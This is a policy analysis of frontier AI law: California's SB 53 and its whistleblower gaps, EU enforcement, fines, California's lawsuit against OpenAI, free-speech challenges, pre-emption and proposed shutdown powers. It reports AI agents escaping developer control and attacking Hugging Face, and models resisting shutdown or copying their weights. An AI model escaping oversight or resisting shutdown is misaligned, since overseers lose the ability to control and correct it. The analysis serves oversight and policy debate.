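Most rules on auditor independence deal with money. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result. But METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI or its assessment of Opus 5.5. One of its staff, Rif Saurous, still told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The pressure comes from the need for access, since an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get to see its next model.

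The Illinois law leaves this pressure in place. A developer that dislikes its report can hire a different auditor the next year, and every auditor will know it. In November, the four experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that California license verification organisations, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign evaluations. Companies would apparently still pay the fees, because the panel also proposed a surcharge on those fees to fund public computing. But if officials assigned the evaluations, auditors would no longer depend on developers for their next assignment, which would address the problem Saurous described better than any rule about fees.

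Officials would find it hard to assign auditors while there are so few of them. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois requirements to restrict the pool considerably, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. If only three or four organisations can do the work, officials will have little choice, and some candidates may already have worked for the company. A newly assigned auditor would also need time to learn the developer's systems. California could reduce that delay by assigning an auditor to the same company for several years, although this would bring back some of the risk that the auditor becomes too friendly with the company.

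### What regulators can demand

The EU AI Office has the broadest powers of inquiry. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The office used its investigatory powers in August 2026 to pursue the missing summaries of training data. If the information it receives is insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. For these evaluations, the office can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

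Because the AI Office picks these experts, they don't need the developer's goodwill. The main weakness is that the office must normally find a company's documents insufficient before it can test the model for compliance, so a well-written but misleading file might never prompt a test.

California's officials have much weaker powers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", as Mission Local put it.

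New York is building its own expertise. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) has opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state can take action against those that don't, but a spokesperson wouldn't explain how, according to The Paypers. Governor Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, a public university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

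A university centre with its own funding doesn't rely on fees from developers, though its independence will depend partly on who its donors are. It may still rely on developers for access. Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but to examine an unreleased model, or to compare a framework with the company's internal test results, the centre would need the developer's cooperation or a DIGIT rule that requires it.

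### Whistleblowers under SB 53

Employees can reveal things that an auditor or regulator wouldn't think to ask about. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some of them, depending on their job and what they report.

| Who | Protected reports | Protected channels |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
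| "Covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate |
| Contractors, board members and outside evaluators | None | None |

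Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can help someone make a pathogen, but its transparency report states the opposite. A salesperson who has seen the results is protected if they tell the attorney general, because a materially false statement violates SB 53. If the company hasn't published anything yet, there may be no violation to report, and protection extends only to a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A contractor who ran the tests may know more than anyone, but has no protection in either case unless a court decides that the contractor was really an employee.

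"Reasonable cause" is a fairly generous standard, since an employee can be wrong and still be protected. For example, California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, but the statute was unclear enough that an employee could reasonably have thought otherwise and told the attorney general. The threshold for catastrophic risk is much harder to apply. The Institute for Law & AI expects it to discourage employees from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI system is difficult to estimate in advance.

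Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation again requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports an honest hunch and is then identified could therefore have no legal protection against retaliation.

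### Who is left out

The sharpest criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they exclude contractors. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and companies frequently use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and all employees, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed the protection for contractors. The California Report had recommended protecting contractors and third parties, and federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways already cover contractors.

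Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies feared leaks of trade secrets and unfair accusations if too many people had protection. These fears might justify limiting what people can reveal or to whom. They are a weaker reason to exclude contractors altogether, because a report to the attorney general doesn't make trade secrets public, and a contractor who tests a model has already seen them.

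Under SB 53, any employee can report a broken rule, such as a false statement, before anyone gets hurt, and a covered employee who warns of a danger needs only a reasonable belief in it. The Public Press therefore reads the law too narrowly when it says that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred, except when they correctly predict a catastrophe. The paper's criticism about money is stronger. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks, and the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000, is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit by the whistleblower is a more serious threat, because the employee can win damages and a court order.

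Illinois adopted the same definition of a covered employee, and Connecticut has also passed a law on AI whistleblowers. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's AI-specific one because it protects contractors and covers a serious danger to even one person. In November, Newsom's experts recommended that California extend its protections to contractors and former employees. Including former employees is important because people often decide to speak only after they have resigned.

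People with a professional connection to a model provider can also report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office, which opened an anonymous channel for this in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors, former workers and job applicants, as well as their colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. However, most frontier developers employ their researchers in California, and European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from dismissing an engineer in San Francisco who used the channel.

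## Penalties, court challenges and the dispute over state and federal power

An auditor or whistleblower can show that a developer has broken a transparency law, but someone with legal authority has to enforce it. In California and New York, only the state's attorney general can seek the laws' main penalties, and must prove the case in court. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can impose fines itself.

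| Law | Who acts | Main breaches | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general, in court | A large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general, in court | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
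| AB 2013 (California) | Probably the attorney general, using consumer law | A developer fails to post the summary of its training data | No penalty of its own; $2,500 per violation under consumer law |
| AI Act (European Union) | European Commission | A provider breaches its duties, withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

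SB 53's penalty depends on how severe the violation is and applies only to large frontier developers. To penalize a smaller frontier developer for breaching its lighter duties, the state would have to rely on some other law. In Illinois, the attorney general may learn of a breach from the annual audits without investigating.

Victims and campaigners can't sue for the penalties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies on 12 November 2026 to halt further development. The coalition therefore needed other legal grounds for its suit.

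In the EU, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which could be a very large share of its income. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The company can respond before the Commission decides and can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

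### A worked example: 13 minutes of revenue

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would take in about $76,000 a minute. That would cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in about 13 minutes and New York's $3 million in about 39. Three per cent of its annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

The company may also escape punishment, so a simple estimate of deterrence multiplies two numbers:

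expected penalty = chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine

If the company could gain $20 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, and had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $100,000 under SB 53 and $120 million under the AI Act. SB 53's fine for a single violation would be less than the gain even if the company were certain to be caught. With the EU's maximum fine, the expected penalty would exceed the gain if the chance of being caught were above 1.7%.

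This estimate leaves out repeated violations and damage to reputation. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, and a developer that skipped tests on several models, then misreported them, could face several penalties. Twenty-one penalties would cost the company more than it gained. A hospital or bank might also drop a supplier that a court had found dishonest about safety, and losing one large contract could cost more than the fine. But the risk of losing customers deters a developer only if they hear about the breach and have another supplier they trust more.

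A company should also expect to pay less than either maximum, because courts and regulators usually reserve the highest fines for the worst cases. The chance of being caught is probably low in California, where the state doesn't automatically receive unredacted documents or test results. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% would increase the expected penalty as much as making the fine five times larger, so audits and whistleblower protections help deter violations as well as provide information.

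### California's suit against OpenAI

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research. OpenAI had placed the model in that category but said it was "confident in our compliance". Under SB 53, only the attorney general could have asked a court to settle the dispute.

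California Attorney General Rob Bonta's first major case against a frontier developer arose instead from the attack on Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

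The suit makes no separate claim under SB 53. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office lists only California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" covers breaches of almost any other statute, the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

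Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and didn't comply with its internal policies. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

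The choice of law makes sense because California officials had already said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. SB 53's penalty clause also allows only monetary penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The state is seeking such an order, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

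With two named defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for the company in the example. But a court might count each misleading statement as a violation, instead of each escape. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

The nuisance claim is less certain. California must show that the harm affects a considerable number of people and outweighs the social value of the conduct. In 2017 a state appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous, which helps Bonta's argument that a business can create a nuisance through its products. But the lead was already in people's homes, while much of the harm Bonta describes, such as attacks on infrastructure, hasn't happened. OpenAI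 can argue that a break-in at one company injured that company and not the public.

The suit may also produce information that SB 53 did not. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could yield a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

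### Federal, state and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is conducting an industry-wide investigation, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Such investigations can take years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, such as a false claim about safety, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates it.

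Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which would help them if they decide to sue. At least eight states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, is suing under consumer-protection and nuisance law and wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. These cases could cost OpenAI far more than a violation of SB 53, but states bring them after the harm has occurred, and they concern different conduct.

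Europe's enforcement has focused more directly on its transparency rules. In August, the AI Office made its first binding requests for information under the AI Act, over missing summaries of training data. A company that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly risks the 3% fine for that alone. The Commission can therefore punish a company for not answering without first proving what it was hiding, whereas California can't do so until a judge enforces a subpoena.

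### When a required disclosure counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have this protection too, so a developer can ask a federal court to block a disclosure law. The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech with a particular content. The state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because the information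 was purely factual and uncontroversial and concerned the terms of the lawyer's own services, and because requiring it was reasonably related to preventing deception. Under this test, a disclosure requirement also cannot be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the reach of that test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned services the centres didn't provide and a controversial subject. It said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

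*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law closer to AI transparency rules. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably violated the First Amendment, because a company couldn't complete them without taking a position on politically contested categories. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

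The same court reached a similar result that year in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, about a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court ruled against the law even though businesses sent the assessments to the state in confidence. It objected that the state made companies give opinions on harmful content and then act as censors.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

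xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before California's law on training data took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI made two main constitutional arguments: that the law compels speech, and that it takes private property, because a trade secret loses its value once competitors can read it.

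Much of AB 2013 fits the *Zauderer* standard for compelled speech well. The number of data points, the dates of collection and the use of synthetic data are facts about the company's own product. Describing how the datasets serve the system's purpose takes more judgement, but unlike the social media reports, it doesn't require a view on a political controversy. xAI can argue that the law has little to do with deception, and that a general wish to inform consumers is too weak a reason to make a company speak. This argument may not succeed, because several federal appeals courts have accepted reasons other than preventing deception.

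For its property argument, xAI has to show that a "high-level summary" would expose a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data after promising secrecy. A company has a much weaker claim if it hands over data knowing the government may disclose it. AB 2013 was enacted more than a year before it took effect, but it also covers systems released as far back as 2022, whose developers chose their data before the law was enacted. xAI's argument is therefore stronger for older models than for new ones.

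In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. If California demands enough detail to make the summaries the law requires useful, it strengthens xAI's complaint about trade secrets, which is weaker when the summaries are vague.

### Which duties in SB 53 are most exposed?

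| Duty | Why a court might uphold it | Main weakness | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and contact details | Plain facts about a product | Almost none | Low |
| Ban on false statements | The First Amendment gives little protection to commercial deception | Deciding when a prediction is misleading | Low |
| Confidential incident reports | Facts about past events, sent to an agency that handles emergencies | Judging whether an event raised catastrophic risk | Low to moderate |
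| Confidential summaries of internal risks | Limited audience | *NetChoice* also involved confidential risk assessments | Moderate |
| Published framework and summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Concerns the developer's own product, in its own words | Requires public opinions on a disputed subject | Highest |

Scientists disagree about how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, and a developer might say that the whole idea is misguided. Requiring that developer to publish thresholds for catastrophic risk arguably forces it to accept the state's description of the problem. The published framework and risk summaries also don't propose a sale, which was one of the Ninth Circuit's reasons for refusing to treat the social media reports as commercial speech.

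California has a good counterargument, because the disclosures SB 53 requires are much closer to a safety warning. The social media law required companies to report their editorial decisions on other people's political speech, while SB 53 requires developers to address whether a product can help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A developer can also choose its own thresholds and explain why it thinks the risk is low.

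If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass deaths would clearly be a compelling interest, and the parties would argue about the law's design instead. A challenger could say that confidential reports would serve the state just as well as public ones. It could also use the exemptions that legislators added to spare smaller firms against the law, by arguing that a law aimed at catastrophe shouldn't exempt companies with equally dangerous models.

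California's climate laws raise a similar question. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but not a related law requiring them to publish their emissions. The court gave no reasons, so the order is only weak evidence that requiring measurements is legally safer than requiring judgements about risk. A state that rewrote SB 53 to require more test scores and fewer general assessments might make it easier to defend and to check.

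### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considers most burdensome, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband funding from some states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

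An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but the federal law must come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications services such as telephone and broadcasting, and it isn't clear that its authority covers training AI models. A company that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would be taking a considerable legal risk.

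The task force also needs a legal ground for each challenge. It could argue that SB 53 unduly burdens trade between states, since the law affects models trained elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Like that ban, SB 53 treats companies inside and outside California equally. The free-speech argument is therefore a more promising ground for attacking disclosure duties.

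The administration has so far gone to court over a law very different from SB 53. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The White House renewed the effort to limit state laws in March 2026, when it recommended a federal law that would pre-empt many state rules.

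The order did not stop the states. New York, Illinois and California have all enacted AI laws since then.

### The argument over fifty regimes

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI companies sell the same models in every state and could face fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and forms. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to. One state could also require what another forbids. Because a developer will usually build one model for the whole country, the strictest large state in effect sets rules for people in other states, who can't vote there.

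California accepts part of this reasoning within its own borders. SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, can't add its own.

The states' best reply is that their frontier laws have not yet become fifty different sets of rules. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share their thresholds and main definitions, and a developer can meet their different reporting deadlines by following the shortest one. The laws also spare smaller companies the heavier duties, so the usual argument that regulation burdens start-ups has little force against them. That argument is stronger against AB 2013, which has no size threshold.

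The differences between state laws may still grow. Illinois requires audits, New York requires registration, and California's experts want a 48-hour deadline and emergency shutdown powers. A company can manage to report the same attack to three states within a few days, but it might not be able to obey three different shutdown orders. The case for pre-emption is therefore stronger for laws that directly control models than for disclosure laws, since a company can usually send the same document to several governments.

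The effect of displacing state laws would depend largely on what replaced them. A federal minimum would give every American some protection and let states add to it. A federal maximum would give companies one set of rules, but if Congress set weak duties or provided no money to enforce them, developers would face less scrutiny than they do now. Banning state laws without setting a federal standard would remove existing duties before anything replaced them. SB 53 takes a middle course by providing for federal incident reports to be accepted in place of state ones.

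The wording of a pre-emption law would also determine whether cases like Bonta's could proceed. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, California could lose SB 53 and still sue OpenAI under older laws for misleading the public. A broader ban on state regulation of AI development could apply to those older laws too, and developers would probably argue that it did.

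## Laws and bills that limit models instead of only requiring disclosure

American state laws let a developer release any frontier model as long as it publishes the required documents, reports honestly and follows its own framework. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, finds that no law in the state sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The EU has a general standard of this kind. American legislators have passed two, but both failed, and they are now drafting more. The table ranks the main limits roughly from weakest to strongest.

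| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed in September; voluntary | None in law | The companies | No need to |
| Duty of care | Proposed in Congress | Foreseeable harm | A court, usually afterwards | Defence at trial, then appeal |
| Duty to reduce systemic risk | In force in the EU | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider, then the European Commission | EU courts |
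| Bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in California, removed in New York | Unreasonable risk of mass casualties or very large damage | The developer, then a court | Defence in court, then appeal |
| Court-ordered suspension | In Anthropic's draft federal bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Opposing the request in court |
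| Restriction or withdrawal from the market | In force in the EU | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | The Commission | Talks with the AI Office, then EU courts |
| Emergency shutdown order | Proposed in California | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | Court review, while the order stays in force |
| Cap on AI research done by AI | Proposed in California | Material risk of catastrophe | State officials | Probably a court challenge |
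| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed in Congress | Any attempt to build it | Congress, in advance | Constitutional challenge |

### Promises and liability

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Regulators could still accuse a company of deceiving the public if it advertised that it followed the accord but secretly ignored it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the federal preference for self-regulation with the laws California was completing that week.

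Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a federal duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Legislators wouldn't have to choose particular tests, because courts would decide in each case whether the developer had been careful enough. However, courts usually decide after someone has been hurt, and no company could compensate the victims of a large biological attack. Judges would also need to know what a careful developer does, and the safety frameworks published under SB 53 could help them.

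### Europe's duty to reduce risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. Providers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a limit on how much risk may remain after mitigation. Signatories of the Code of Practice decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable using criteria they write themselves, but the Commission can disagree with their decision.

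If it does, Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. To request new safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an official evaluation. For withdrawal, a more drastic step, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

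The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

The power to withdraw a model covers only the EU market. A Californian company could still test the model in California or use it for research, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

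### SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly, which Mission Local calls a kill switch. The protocol would have had to explain when the developer would shut the model down. Officials could not have done so themselves, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

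Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from certain weapons, $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a largely autonomous model, or comparably serious harm. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent danger, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

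The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul's amendment removed this provision.

A ban on "unreasonable" risk covers dangers that legislators haven't thought of, but developers may struggle to apply it. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. One court might accept that for a product with hundreds of millions of users, while another might find any avoidable chance of mass murder unreasonable. The estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 100. The developer would have to decide before release and might not learn for years whether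 a court agreed.

### Anthropic's bill and the federal alternatives

Anthropic has privately offered members of Congress a draft bill that would replace "unreasonable" with a narrower test. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, published in October, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

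Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and the company could oppose the request before the judge decided.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has a direct interest in that clause because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, CNA reports. Going through a judge would give companies more protection against an arbitrary order, but it could be slow in an emergency. For example, an evaluator might finish its assessment on a Monday and report on Thursday, and the department might then prepare its case over the weekend, while the model kept running.

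Anthropic based the draft on a policy paper it published in June. The paper's rules would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, which SB 53 exempts from its heavier duties. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage or deaths above the draft's thresholds. A judge could in principle still have halted a model in 2026, because the test for halting one concerns future risk, but the department would have had to show that a far worse attack was imminent.

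Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House last summer. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Representative Ro Khanna has instead suggested a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face attack. The institute could regulate a cause of such behaviour, but it would first need agreement on which training methods are dangerous.

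### State standards and shutdown orders in California

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed independent evaluators would test companies' models during training, development and deployment, and send the state their unredacted findings.

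According to Wiblin, who supports the plan, companies would have to prove that they complied. If a company couldn't, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general has to prove a breach and can seek only a fine.

The report also proposes emergency shutdown orders. Each company would first need a tested plan for containing its models. Evaluators would look for ways the plan might fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying its weights to another server. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that companies would prepare these plans with their cloud providers and that measures would include stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access.

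The company would be responsible for acting first. If it couldn't or wouldn't, and state officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, they could issue an order. UA.News reports that the order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. For example, they might cut a model's agents off from the internet while leaving the model available to hospitals as a chatbot.

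California's order would be much faster than the procedure in Anthropic's bill, but a mistake would cost more. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns about $110 million a day, so a three-day shutdown of all its models could cost it $330 million, in addition to its customers' losses. Legislators would have to decide whether the state should pay for the losses if a court later found the order unjustified. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the shutdown power as a denial of due process, and the other rules as violations of free speech or as regulation beyond California's borders.

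Even a lawful order to disable a model might fail. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

### Limits on AI that builds its successors

In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs its successor without human input, and the successor then does the same. Supporters of limits fear this would speed up development so much that people could no longer check each new model before it built the next one.

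California's report would make companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share if it created a material risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a company uses 1 million chip-hours a month and gives 300,000 of them (30%) to AI systems that do AI research. A 20% cap would cut that to 200,000. But if the company expanded its total to 1.5 million chip-hours, it could still give them 300,000 and comply. A cap on the fixed amount of computing power would avoid this problem, although it would need frequent revision as chips and methods improved. Under either cap, the law would also have to define AI research carefully. Wiblin warns that companies might otherwise relabel it, and a coding assistant that works alongside a human engineer would be hard to classify.

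The report recommends giving the state this power without using it yet. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, argues that the cap should start immediately because the danger may not become clear until it is too late to act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has endorsed the report's proposals for standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin points out that he didn't mention the cap.

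On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. They would also have to assess risks before training or internal use, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing further. A waiting period is easier to check than a share of computing power and gives evaluators time to work, but it doesn't slow research once it ends. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

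A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Officials would not have to judge whether a particular superintelligent system is safe, but they would still have to determine whether a system is superintelligent, preferably before a company finishes building it.

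### How soon California could act

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings*, 2026). Newsom didn't name the lawmakers, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Senator Josh Becker's bill would make developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety and have outsiders verify it (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

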